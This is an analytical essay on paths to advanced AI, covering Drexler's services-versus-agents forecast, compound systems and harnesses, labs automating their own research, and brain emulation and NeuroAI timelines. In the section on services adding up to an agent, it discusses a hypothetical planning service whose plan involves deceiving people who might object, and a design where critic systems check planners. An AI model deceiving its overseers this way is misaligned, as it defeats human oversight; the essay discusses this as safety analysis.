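Developing new services is AI research, so Drexler's case depends on AI being able to do research. He argues that advances in AI will gradually make it possible to automate every human task, including the AI research tasks people still do. All of AI research could therefore be automated gradually, and each step can speed up the steps after it.

Drexler's evidence came from 2017, when researchers used reinforcement learning to find better network designs and better variants of gradient descent. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected this to continue for some time. His conclusion follows from his premises, but the first premise assumes a great deal and he gives no dates.

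Drexler then argues that AI research doesn't need a self-improving agent. The research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a machine that can do everything. Combining them all in one agent would make the engineering harder without improving the results. Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives a modest historical example of a tool that sped up the whole field without improving itself. For each family of models, researchers used to work out by hand the slopes that gradient descent needs. A programming tool called Theano automated the calculation, which allowed many more people to build neural networks.

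In Drexler's scheme, AI research could produce general-purpose agents but doesn't need them. Others had argued that self-improving AI would almost unavoidably turn into such agents, or that agents would be too valuable for anyone to resist building them. Drexler answers that AI can improve without a self-improving machine, and that customers value results such as a spacecraft design or a proof, which services can deliver. He still expects scientific curiosity to encourage people to build agents, and he admits that advanced services would make this easier.

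He also offers the scheme as advice, because he thinks services are safer than agents. This makes the forecast harder to test, since companies could ignore the advice and build agents without showing that the advice was bad.

### Would one model do better?

Shah agreed that services would come first, because systems built from separate parts tend to be available sooner and to need less computation. But he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. He based this on deep learning's record in vision and language, where networks trained as a whole, from input to output, had beaten systems with a more structured design. His argument is close to Sutton's bitter lesson, with the division of labour as the built-in human knowledge.

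Dividing a job among services creates more places for it to fail. If planning, retrieval and coding each succeed 95 percent of the time, and a failure in any of them spoils the result, the answer is right 0.95³, or about 86 percent, of the time. If a checker then catches four out of five wrong answers and the system repairs them, less than 3 percent of all answers stay wrong. A single model that gets the whole job right 98 percent of the time would still be better, and simpler. The choice depends on error rates, which change with every new model.

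Alexander raised the related concern that some jobs, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and that people handle them with common sense that comes from knowing thousands of other subjects. Drexler agreed that such jobs need broad knowledge of the world and perhaps new kinds of AI design, but argued that a system with broad knowledge can still be a service.

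Language models then showed that broad knowledge can make services cheaper. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early model of this kind, a month after Drexler's report. Suppose that a specialised model costs $10 million to train from scratch, while a general model costs $500 million to train and $1 million to adapt to each job. Specialised models are cheaper for 20 jobs, at $200 million in total against $520 million, but the general model is cheaper for 100 jobs, at $600 million against $1 billion. The general model has the lower total cost once there are at least 56 jobs. These prices are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the knowledge jobs share is expensive and adaptation is cheap.

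Drexler's report left this possibility out. He has since acknowledged that he imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model can translate, summarise, hold a conversation, write code and answer medical questions. He also accepts that language models weaken his argument that a single system that broad would be too complicated to build. This part of the forecast failed. Shah predicted the failure fairly well in his objection, although he was writing about agents, not models that people can use for many jobs.

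The models are general, but their roles have stayed specialised. Developers fine-tune a general model, training it further on a narrower set of examples, or give it instructions for one job. They may also replace it with a smaller model that does the job almost as well and costs less to run. Drexler was therefore partly right about the specialised services customers would get, but wrong about how companies would make them, because the expensive training is general.

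In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) goes further and writes that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. If specialisation is defined that broadly, no system could count as evidence against the claim, so it is no longer a forecast. Other researchers support a narrower version of the idea. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, calls for AI to specialise. This is a recommendation rather than a forecast, though, and companies have so far found that one large model with many uses sells very well.

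### Do customers want agents?

Alexander expected pressure to build agents even in a world full of excellent services. In his example, a service for a paperclip factory would study how people have obtained paperclips and suggest plans. A manager would read them and perhaps make paperclips 10 percent more effectively. An agent free to act on its own plans could do far more, so sooner or later someone would want one. Alexander knew that Drexler disagreed, but wrote that he didn't understand why.

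Drexler answers that the pressure to hand over control depends on the kind of decision. In a market or on a battlefield, a fast reaction can matter so much that people hand over control of tactics despite the risk. Strategic decisions have higher stakes but leave people time to read the advice before acting on it, so they gain little by giving up control. This is plausible for a general choosing a war plan, but less so for the many small decisions in an office, where nobody's life is at stake and reading the advice takes most of the time the machine was supposed to save.

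Companies have bet on the demand that Alexander predicted. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told Axios at the start of 2026 that answering questions would be the least useful thing AI could do a year later (*2026 is AI's "show me the money" year*, 2026). She expected assistants that run constantly in the background, anticipate what people need, and make decisions for them. Sequoia Capital's essay *2026* calls the performance of long-running agents the one exponential curve to bet on. Simo sells these products and Sequoia invests in companies that make them, so neither is a neutral judge of their usefulness. But their statements are good evidence of what the industry is trying to sell, which was the subject of Drexler's claim about weak incentives.

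Whether this refutes him depends on what he meant by an agent. In his report, he warned against a single machine that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world. He explicitly allowed for stable agents that do a set task, and counted them among the services. A programming agent that works on a bug for six hours and then stops fits that description, as do most agents now on sale, whose parameters stay fixed after release. An assistant that never stops and decides for itself what its user needs is much closer to what he warned against.

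The claim that practical incentives for general agents are weak has therefore mostly failed. After seeing what language models could do, Drexler wrote that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought and that people seem likely to build them. He still saw no good argument that a single powerful agent is worth more than a well-organised set of services. Even *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an essay that recommends his work, lists when people might still want agents among the questions he leaves underexplored. His claim about machines that rewrite themselves can't be judged yet, because no company sells such a machine.

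### When services add up to an agent

The four services in the bus example stop when the office has its ranking. Suppose the office instead tells the planning service to increase passenger numbers, lets it adjust fares and timetables, stores the results in a file and restarts the whole process every night. None of the four services has changed, but together they now pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions, which makes the combination an agent.

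Drexler knew that some combinations of services could behave unexpectedly, but he argued that a collection of services doesn't have to act like one decision-maker, even if each service can be described as pursuing a small goal. Shah supports him by pointing to game theory, which is largely the study of how groups of rational actors produce results that no single rational actor would choose. So a set of services need not be an agent, though any particular set might still be one. A well-run company, for example, consists of people with separate jobs and different interests, and it can still pursue profit quite consistently.

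In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why nobody would assemble an agent from services as soon as the parts were available. Shah gave what he took to be Drexler's answer, that services could do anything such an agent could do, but said he didn't agree with it. Dai then asked about a planning service given the task of curing cancer. Its job is limited, but its plan could still involve deceiving anyone who might object, and someone in a hurry could send the plan straight to machines that carry it out. Shah replied that the dangerous steps would then be in a written plan, where people can find them more easily than inside a machine's reasoning. He admitted that he couldn't really say why this made the problem different in kind.

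Shah's reply fairly describes an advantage, but people get it only if they read the plan. The design that Drexler recommends in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from around the end of 2025, is likewise safe only if people follow it. Several planning systems compete, other systems criticise their proposals, people choose among the proposals, and specialised systems carry out limited tasks on fixed budgets. Since critics and planners have opposing jobs, Drexler thinks they are unlikely to cooperate against their users. The safety comes from this organisation rather than from the number of systems, so anyone who removes the critics to save time or money loses that safety.

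Dai also doubted Drexler's view of the timing. Drexler hoped that very capable services would exist for a while before comparable agents, so that people could use the services to prepare defences. Dai saw no reason to expect such an interval, since whoever had the services could build the agent almost at once. The question remains open because both were writing about systems more capable than today's. Developments since then favour Dai, because each new general-purpose model can be used to improve both services and agents as soon as a company releases it.

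### Combined systems in 2026

In February 2024, Matei Zaharia and colleagues published *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems* on a University of California, Berkeley blog. They wrote that the best results increasingly came from compound AI systems and not only from single models. A compound system combines several interacting parts, such as repeated calls to a model, a search engine and a program that runs code. Drexler quotes this post in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* and adds that compound systems have since become dominant. He gives no figures for this claim and has an obvious interest in its being true, but the techniques he has in mind are easy to find.

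The simplest is tool use, in which a model hands part of a job to ordinary software. A model that has to multiply two long numbers can write a line of code and let a computer run it. Willem Avé, head of product at the payments company Square, told Axios that companies would find more creative ways to connect agents to deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. This would make the results less variable. Tool use fits Drexler's expectation that trained models and conventional programs would work side by side.

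Another technique is routing, in which a small program sends each question to the model that should answer it. Suppose a large model costs 10 cents per answer and a small one costs 1 cent, and the small one can handle 80 percent of the questions. With perfect routing, the average cost is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 cents, 72 percent less than sending everything to the large model. As long as bigger models cost more to run, routing will be a strong commercial reason to keep several models. Some developers also build teams of agents, in which one model divides up a task and directs others that work on the pieces, much as the planning service did for the transport office.

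Most agents also run inside a harness, the software that surrounds the model, gives it tools and manages its memory. When a long task produces more text than the model can take in at once, the harness may replace the older text with a summary. Sequoia Capital describes the harness as one of two ways to keep an agent on track over a long task. The other is to train the model further. Large laboratories do most of this training, while companies that build applications compete on their harnesses.

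A test result from September 2026 shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system has to work out for itself what to do, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

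A buyer who knew only the model's name could not have predicted either score, so Drexler was right that people should pay attention to what a whole system can do. But the better harness helped one general model keep track of its own work rather than adding a team of specialists. Better models also raised the score by more than the better harness did. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score of any leading model was about 0.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which gives the fairest comparison. The difference between the two harnesses may also shrink if developers train future models to manage their own memory, as one would expect from Shah's argument.

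Useful AI has come as systems of several parts, as forecast. The parts are less varied than Drexler expected, because many are copies of the same few general-purpose models with different instructions. Reusing models brings savings, but a flaw in one model can affect the planner, the coder and the checker at once.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Drexler's forecast about automated research is the most important one, because a service that develops new services would make the rest of his scheme possible. The only detailed figures on such automation come from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

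The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the share of research it does. A model can write thousands of lines of routine code while a person makes the few decisions that determine whether an experiment is worth running. Anthropic published a better measure in September 2026, reporting that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the result. Anthropic also sells Claude to programmers, and high figures help advertise it.

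OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The trade publication Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

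If the figures are even roughly correct, Drexler was right that AI research would be automated task by task, inside ordinary research organisations, with people moving from doing the work to directing it. This began without any machine having to rewrite itself. He was less accurate about the tools, since he expected many specialised programs and the laboratories mostly use general-purpose models.

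Anthropic says this trend could end in a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which it calls recursive self-improvement. It says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable. Drexler might object to the word "self", because the successor would be a new model and the old one would not change. The objection is correct, but it matters less than it did in 2019. He was arguing against a machine that kept the whole process hidden inside itself, and a single model that wrote the code, chose the experiments and judged the results would come close to that even if its parameters never changed.

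The effect on AI's general abilities is uncertain as well. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating research and development would not be enough to produce superintelligence. Drexler's argument from premises doesn't settle the question, because it shows that automated research could keep improving AI but not how much each improvement would be worth. His claim that a development service could build whatever a client asks for is therefore the forecast to watch. Today people can often get a new service in minutes, without any research, by writing instructions for a general-purpose model. But if the model can't already do the task, somebody still has to find the data, decide what counts as success and check that the result works.

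## The case for emulating the brain

An experienced employee given a job that nobody has done before can usually find the information they need, work out what a good result would be, and check whether they have achieved it. Advocates of whole brain emulation want to copy this ability instead of designing it. An accurate enough copy of someone's brain could do whatever that person could do.

The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible. Supporters of other approaches use this fact too, arguing that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. Sarma and colleagues describe a problem with that inference, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed in 2012. All observers live on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether this happens on one Earth-like planet in ten or on one in 10^1,000, so their own existence can't tell them which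 is true. Shulman and Bostrom thought the inference could survive this problem, partly because octopuses, crows and elephants evolved some similar abilities. The case for emulation doesn't need the inference, because a brain that evolved through an extraordinary fluke would be no harder to copy than one that evolves everywhere.

### Running a program that nobody understands

Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about emulation since the 1990s, compares emulating a brain to moving old software to a new machine. Suppose a company depends on an undocumented payroll program from 1983. Its engineers could study the program until they understood every tax rule in it, and then write a replacement. Or they could write an emulator, a program that makes a modern computer carry out the old processor's instructions. To do this, they need to know what the processor does when it adds two numbers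 or fetches one from memory, but not why the program subtracts 7 percent from some salaries, because the emulated processor will subtract it anyway.

Hobbyists have done something closer to brain emulation with the MOS 6502, a processor found in early home computers. They photographed the chip, traced its wiring and simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran Donkey Kong and two other games on this simulation and studied it with standard neuroscience methods, such as disabling one transistor at a time to see which games stopped working. The simulation could run the games even though these methods revealed little about how the processor works.

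A brain is much harder to emulate than the chip. The chip's transistors are nearly alike and engineers already knew how they behave, so the wiring diagram contained almost all the information needed. Neurons come in many types, and nobody has a complete description of how they behave. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation needs some understanding of function, because researchers have to recognise which data are relevant and test whether a model behaves correctly. They claim that this requires far less than a full theory of how a brain thinks.

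The comparison with software also depends on scale separation, which means that a system has a level of detail below which a simple summary can replace the finer processes. Computers are designed so that small variations in voltage don't change a 1 into a 0, so an emulator can ignore the electronics and copy only the bits. Physicists can likewise predict the light of a laser without following each of its atoms, but they can't do the same with turbulent water, in which small eddies affect large ones. Emulation requires the brain to have such a level.

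Nobody knows whether the brain has such a level. Experimenters have influenced an animal's decision about what it senses by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances can have large effects. But brains keep working despite a lot of internal noise, which suggests that much of the fine detail doesn't matter. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 guide to two sections of Bostrom's book, the physicist Richard Jones argues that emulation is infeasible because it would have to simulate molecules.

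### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a May 2007 workshop in Oxford of specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. They thought emulation had an advantage as a research goal because its steps were well defined, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. The comparison was fair in 2008, but scaling laws have since given machine learning researchers a partial measure.

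The roadmap divides the work into scanning, translation and simulation. Workshop participants generally agreed that scanning would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide or less. A full map of a human brain at roughly this resolution would take up about a billion terabytes, even compressed. Electron microscopes could already resolve such detail, but only in tiny pieces of tissue. The difficulty was processing a whole brain without losing or damaging slices.

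Translation means turning the images into a model. Software has to correct distortions, trace the neurons, find the synapses, identify the cell types and estimate how strongly each connection acts. Sandberg and Bostrom saw serious uncertainty in this step, because an electron microscope shows shapes well but reveals little about a cell's chemistry. They proposed testing the method on a piece of tissue whose function was already known. Scanning would be far simpler if researchers could work out that function from the images alone; otherwise, they would need another kind of scan as well.

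In the last step, a computer runs the model and connects it to a simulated body and surroundings. The roadmap estimates that a realistic body would need around 10^14 FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) and convincing surroundings several times that, a tiny fraction of what the brain itself would need. A newly started emulation might still need time to learn to use its unfamiliar body.

The roadmap then proposes emulating a worm or another simple creature first, followed by an insect or a snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. Researchers could train a snail before scanning it, then check whether the emulation still responded as trained. This would be a good test because a generic model of a snail would fail it.

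Sandberg and Bostrom also list several degrees of success. A "species generic" emulation would behave and learn as humans typically do, without being a copy of any one person, so it would presumably have to learn a profession before it could practise one. An "individual" emulation would keep most of one person's memories and skills. A further degree requires the emulation to be able to fill a social role, such as a normal job. A copy of a good engineer that reached this degree could start work at once, and its owner could run as many copies as the available computers allowed.

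Progress since 2008 has been uneven. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recordings of neural activity now capture about a hundred times more data, counting the number of neurons and how often they are sampled. No method can yet record every spike from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons, and models of animal brains reproduce only some behaviours. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, says a group is working on a new edition of the roadmap.

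### How much detail, and when computers could handle it

The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules to quantum physics. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought emulation would need something between level 4, where each neuron is a simple unit that fires, and level 6, where the model also tracks chemicals inside small compartments of each cell. Two people hoped a coarser model would be enough. Two others thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, although later ones could use simpler models once researchers knew what to leave out.

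For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the number of parts, the calculations per part and the number of time steps per second. At level 5, the model divides neurons into compartments and tracks the electrical state of each. The roadmap assumes 10^15 compartments, 1,000 operations per compartment per step, and 10,000 steps per second, which makes 10^22 FLOP/s. In 2007 a million dollars bought about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s of ordinary computing, so the price of computing had to fall by a factor of more than a billion for the same money to buy a level 5 simulation. Ordinary computers were improving tenfold every 6.4 years, and at that rate the price would fall far enough by 2068. Supercomputers were improving faster, tenfold every 3.7 years.

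| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s needed | Earliest year, ordinary computers | Earliest year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels within neurons | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Chemicals within neurons | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
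| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

These are the earliest years in which $1 million would buy enough computing to run one human brain in real time, if prices keep falling at the same rate. They are not estimates of when anyone will have a brain model to run. A project with $1 billion could start 19 years earlier on the first trend and 11 on the second. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that, if level 5 is detailed enough, full human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

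The supercomputer dates seem too early for a budget of $1 million. They appear to start from Roadrunner, a machine that passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, but the roadmap elsewhere gives its price as about $100 million. At the assumed rate, a hundredfold difference in price corresponds to about seven years, which moves level 5 from 2033 to about 2040. Multiplying the entries for level 4 also gives 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the figure in the table, which adds another four to six years for that level. The choice of level matters more than either correction, because level 6 needs ten million times as much computing as level 4.

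Computing was also the part that advocates had least reason to worry about, because gamers, businesses and scientists pay for faster computers whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. Few people outside the field need machines that can handle thousands of blocks of brain tissue or software that infers a synapse's strength from its picture. Sandberg and Bostrom considered these technologies the hardest to forecast, since few researchers worked on them and they had no large market.

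### Sandberg's probability model

The hardware table doesn't give a date for emulation itself. To estimate one, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, wrote a program that generates 100,000 possible futures by drawing each uncertain quantity at random. Emulation arrives in each future when the last of its requirements is met:

arrival = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

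For hardware, the program randomly picks a level of detail from a range centred on level 5, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing. The price curves eventually flatten because Sandberg assumed that physical limits would stop the improvement. He assumed that serious work on scanning would begin within 30 years and then take ten years, give or take ten. Neuroscience starts at the same time but has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because he saw no good way to estimate how long it would take to work out how to interpret the scans.

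In one such future, serious research might begin in 2030, scanning succeed in 2042, sufficient hardware arrive in 2048 and neuroscientists finish in 2055. Emulation would then arrive in 2055, and faster computers would not have brought it sooner.

In the futures where brain emulation arrives, it does so by 2053 in a quarter of cases, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. The chance of success before 2040 is only 2.4 percent. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

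Sarma and colleagues seem to be mistaken in attributing an "approximately 50 percent probability" of emulation by 2064 to the 2008 roadmap. The roadmap's forecasts are the hardware dates in the table and the rough conclusion about mid-century. The 2064 median comes from Sandberg's paper six years later, and it applies only if emulation arrives at all, a condition they leave out. In 20 percent of his futures, computers never become good enough. Counting those as failures moves the median to between 2064 and 2080, when 62.5 percent of the successful futures have emulation. Even this assumes that the brain is computable and that scans can show what matters, since Sandberg did not try to put a probability on either.

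The median also depends heavily on projected computing prices. Earlier versions of Sandberg's paper used older price data, which gave a median of 2059 for successful futures, but 51 percent of futures never reached emulation. Hanson praised the paper but thought it very implausible that computing would soon stop getting cheaper for good, or that the money available for such a project would never grow. Sandberg's final version includes a calculation with no floor on prices. It gives a median of 2115, because a simple exponential curve follows the slower long-run trend and misses the faster improvement after 2000.

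Sandberg recommends treating the predictions very sceptically, since they mostly combine his own guesses. The model is more useful for showing how the order of events matters. If hardware comes last, people will get plenty of warning, because researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and will be waiting for bigger computers. If neuroscience comes last, emulation could arrive suddenly after decades of apparent failure, when computers are already fast enough to run a huge number of copies. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares this to picking the lock on another civilisation's technology, where better tools produce nothing useful for years until the lock opens and all the technology becomes available at once.

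### Hanson's argument that AI would be slower

To judge which approach will come first, we need to estimate when both emulation and its rivals will arrive. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated people, or "ems", Hanson expected ems within about a century and thought that AI built by other means would probably take longer.

Hanson's evidence was an informal poll of researchers he met who had long experience in one subfield of AI. He asked them how far their subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent, and most had noticed no acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson trusted these answers more than direct forecasts because they drew on what experts had seen in their own subfields, rather than on guesses about the future of the whole field.

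This argument doesn't require emulation to come quickly. Even if it took until 2115, as in the slowest version of Sandberg's model, it would still arrive about a century before AI that needed 200 years from 2016. The argument depends most on whether the rate in the poll would continue.

That slow pace has not continued for language models. On MMLU, the set of exams that Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla, the best language models' scores rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent in 2024, according to Sarma and colleagues. Human experts score about 90 percent, so the models covered roughly nine tenths of the remaining distance in four years. Some of that gain may come from leaked test questions, and passing exams is easier than doing a job. But at Hanson's faster rate, the models would have covered only about 2 percent of the total distance to human level in that time.

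The poll was also weak because it treated AI as a set of separate subfields, each advancing through its own discoveries. General-purpose models improved many subfields together, which a researcher who had spent 20 years on one of them had little reason to expect. Researchers also had to judge their progress against an end point nobody had reached, so "5 percent" may have meant little more than "not much". Hanson's method could still be right about kinds of work in which progress remains slow, and a strict definition of human-level AI includes those too. But it is now a much weaker argument that emulation will come first, because that argument depended on all of AI staying slow.

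### Why Bostrom expected AI to come first

Bostrom had reached a different conclusion from Hanson before the recent progress in language models. In *Superintelligence* he gave emulation some chance of being the fastest route. He thought there was a strong case that it would eventually succeed, because it needs many incremental improvements but no theoretical breakthrough. According to the reading group's summary, the necessary technologies would arrive very roughly mid-century. Still, he thought AI was fairly likely to come first even if emulation research went quickly, since a partial emulation might teach engineers enough to build brain-inspired AI.

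Hanson and Bostrom agreed about much of the evidence, and both thought the steps towards emulation were clearer than those towards AI. But a route with unknown steps could be short or long. Hanson used the past rate of progress to rule out a short route to AI, whereas Bostrom left the possibility open. Events since then have favoured Bostrom's judgement, but they have not yet supported his particular reason, that AI might come from partial emulations, because today's general-purpose models did not develop that way.

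Other researchers disagreed even more widely. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46 percent of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence chose whole brain emulation, while none of the respondents among the 100 most cited authors in AI did. Neither group was neutral, because the conferences attracted people interested in unusual routes to general intelligence and the most cited authors had built their careers on other methods. The question asked about contributions, so the 46 percent did not necessarily expect emulation to arrive first.

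*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a more recent survey, collects experts' forecasts about computer systems that could have experiences. It gives reasons to think that emulations, if they ever come, will probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence. It notes that machine learning systems already exist, while emulation still lacks adequate scanning and computing. One respondent pointed to the Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, as an example of past efforts that failed to reach their ambitious goals.

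The same survey mentions that AI could speed up emulation, for instance by helping with the research. Sandberg's model leaves out such help, so his dates could be too late. But this is a poor reason to expect practical AI to rest on emulation, because the more an emulation project depends on AI that can do neuroscientists' work, the more likely that AI is to be doing other people's work already.

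### Emulation as a hedge

Someone who accepts all this might still want to fund emulation research. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects general AI soon. He estimates that developers are increasing the effective computing power behind their models about 100,000-fold in four years. This can't continue for long. Companies can hardly spend more than $100 billion to $1 trillion on a single computing cluster, chips can be specialised for AI only once, and most of the talented people will soon be working in the field. Aschenbrenner concludes that general AI will probably arrive during this rapid growth or else take much longer.

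Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the Oxford workshop, is interested in the second possibility, that a trillion-dollar cluster is not enough. In that case, hiring human researchers may be cheaper than scaling up further, and progress will depend on new ideas. Koene thinks some of these may have to come from studying the brain, so people who want to hedge their bets should start now. The four largest spenders on data centres already invest a combined sum within Aschenbrenner's range each year, though across many sites, so the limit Aschenbrenner described may be close.

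Brain emulation can be worth funding as a hedge even if it will probably not be needed. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10 percent chance that learning from data stalls for decades, and an even chance that emulation would then be the fastest alternative. Emulation would therefore have a 5 percent chance of producing the first human-level AI. These numbers are invented, but a funder who accepted them would have reason to support a serious research programme while still putting most of the money into machine learning.

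Emulation is a useful hedge only if it does not fail for the same reasons as machine learning, and it meets this condition fairly well. Sarma and colleagues note that it has different technical bottlenecks, so a stall in deep learning need not stop it. A shortage of new training text, for example, would not make brain scans worse. But a stall would deprive emulation of the help it might have had from better AI, leaving it on the timeline predicted by a model like Sandberg's. If machine learning disappoints in the 2030s, emulation that arrives in the 2060s would be of little use to a company, though it may suit a government or a foundation.

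Koene partly avoids this problem because he doesn't require a finished emulation. He wants researchers to learn how the brain combines the different methods its parts use, which studies of one region at a time could miss. They would build models from detailed scans of particular brains, then follow a single thought through a model from beginning to end to see what caused what. Such a model might give AI developers a useful idea long before anyone could emulate a whole person. The hedge could therefore produce results sooner, but it would also be less distinctive, because a funder who mainly wants ideas could pay for other kinds of neuroscience.

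Funders also have a reason not to wait for machine learning to stall before they support brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that money spent late can easily buy more microscopes and computers, but is much less effective at speeding up our understanding of neurons. If neuroscience turns out to be the slowest part, as it was in about a third of Sandberg's futures, a funder who starts in 2035 could not make up the lost years just by spending more.

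## The case for borrowing from the brain without copying it

Researchers who work on brain-inspired AI increasingly call their field NeuroAI. They hope to learn how the brain solves a particular problem, such as learning new facts without forgetting old ones, and then write a program that solves it in a similar way.

The best-known defence of this approach is *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues. Demis Hassabis is a neuroscientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He and his co-authors assume that very few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine would work, so they want to search near the one design known to work, the human brain. They expect neuroscience to suggest methods that engineers haven't thought of and to show which existing methods deserve more effort. If an algorithm gives disappointing results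 but the brain turns out to use it too, developers have a reason to keep improving it.

Hassabis and his co-authors want to borrow the brain's goals and procedures, whereas whole brain emulation depends on modelling its physical parts. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished these three levels: a system's goal, the procedure that achieves it and the parts that carry out the procedure. A cash register's goal, for example, is to add prices. Its procedure might be to add the digits column by column and carry, and its parts might be gears or transistors.

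### How much neuroscience supplied

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation held a workshop on NeuroAI for about seventy researchers and programme managers. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) present its conclusions in *NeuroAI and Beyond* and trace the major leaps in AI to neuroscience. If they are right, the next leap may well come from neuroscience too. But a discovery about the brain can supply an idea, confirm one that engineers already had, or only give that idea a name.

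Convolutional networks, which Sutton counts among the successes of general methods, are the best evidence that brain research can supply machine learning with useful ideas. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in a cat's visual cortex. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, and others responded to that edge anywhere in a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with layers modelled on both kinds of cell in 1980, and LeCun later trained similar networks to read handwriting. In a modern network, an edge filter might give 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0 at four neighbouring positions. The next layer keeps only the largest number, 0.9, and would get the same number if the edge moved one position to the side.

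Even here, engineers added a lot that didn't come from the brain. LeCun trained his filters with backpropagation, which fits poorly with what biologists know about synapses. A convolutional network also copies its filters from one place to another, which a brain can't do with the strengths of its synapses. And it took 53 years from the cat experiments until AlexNet won most researchers over to the idea.

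Temporal-difference learning, a method at the heart of much reinforcement learning, has a more complicated history. The program keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow each situation, and corrects it by the error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone brings food, so V(tone) is 1. An experimenter then shows the rat a light before the tone and gives no food. With γ at 1, the error when the tone begins is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and a step size of 0.1 raises V(light) from 0 to 0.1. A rule that learned only from food would have left V(light) at 0. Real animals also learn to respond to the light, an effect psychologists call second-order conditioning.

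Hassabis and colleagues say that this effect was particularly important when Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the method around 1981. Wolfram Schultz later found that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal the same kind of error. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, write that both animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper, which shares only a few authors with it, says more cautiously that Sutton and Barto had formalised the dopamine signal independently, which fits the dates better. Psychology supplied the idea and brain recordings later confirmed it, so whether neuroscience gets the credit depends on whether "neuroscience" includes psychology. Hassabis and colleagues say they use the word that way.

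Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of memory directly inspired experience replay, a technique used in DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. According to these theories, the hippocampus stores an event after a single exposure and then replays it during sleep or rest, so that the neocortex can absorb it slowly. DQN stored past moments of play and trained on random samples of them. Without this, it would have trained on long runs of nearly identical frames, which makes learning unstable.

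DeepMind's founders know what motivated their own team, and neuroscience may have persuaded it to use experience replay. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already described the technique for learning robots in 1992, three years before the main paper on the two-part theory of memory. The theory also owed something to AI. Hassabis and colleagues explain that its proponents were trying to solve a problem known from artificial networks, which tend to forget one task when they learn the next.

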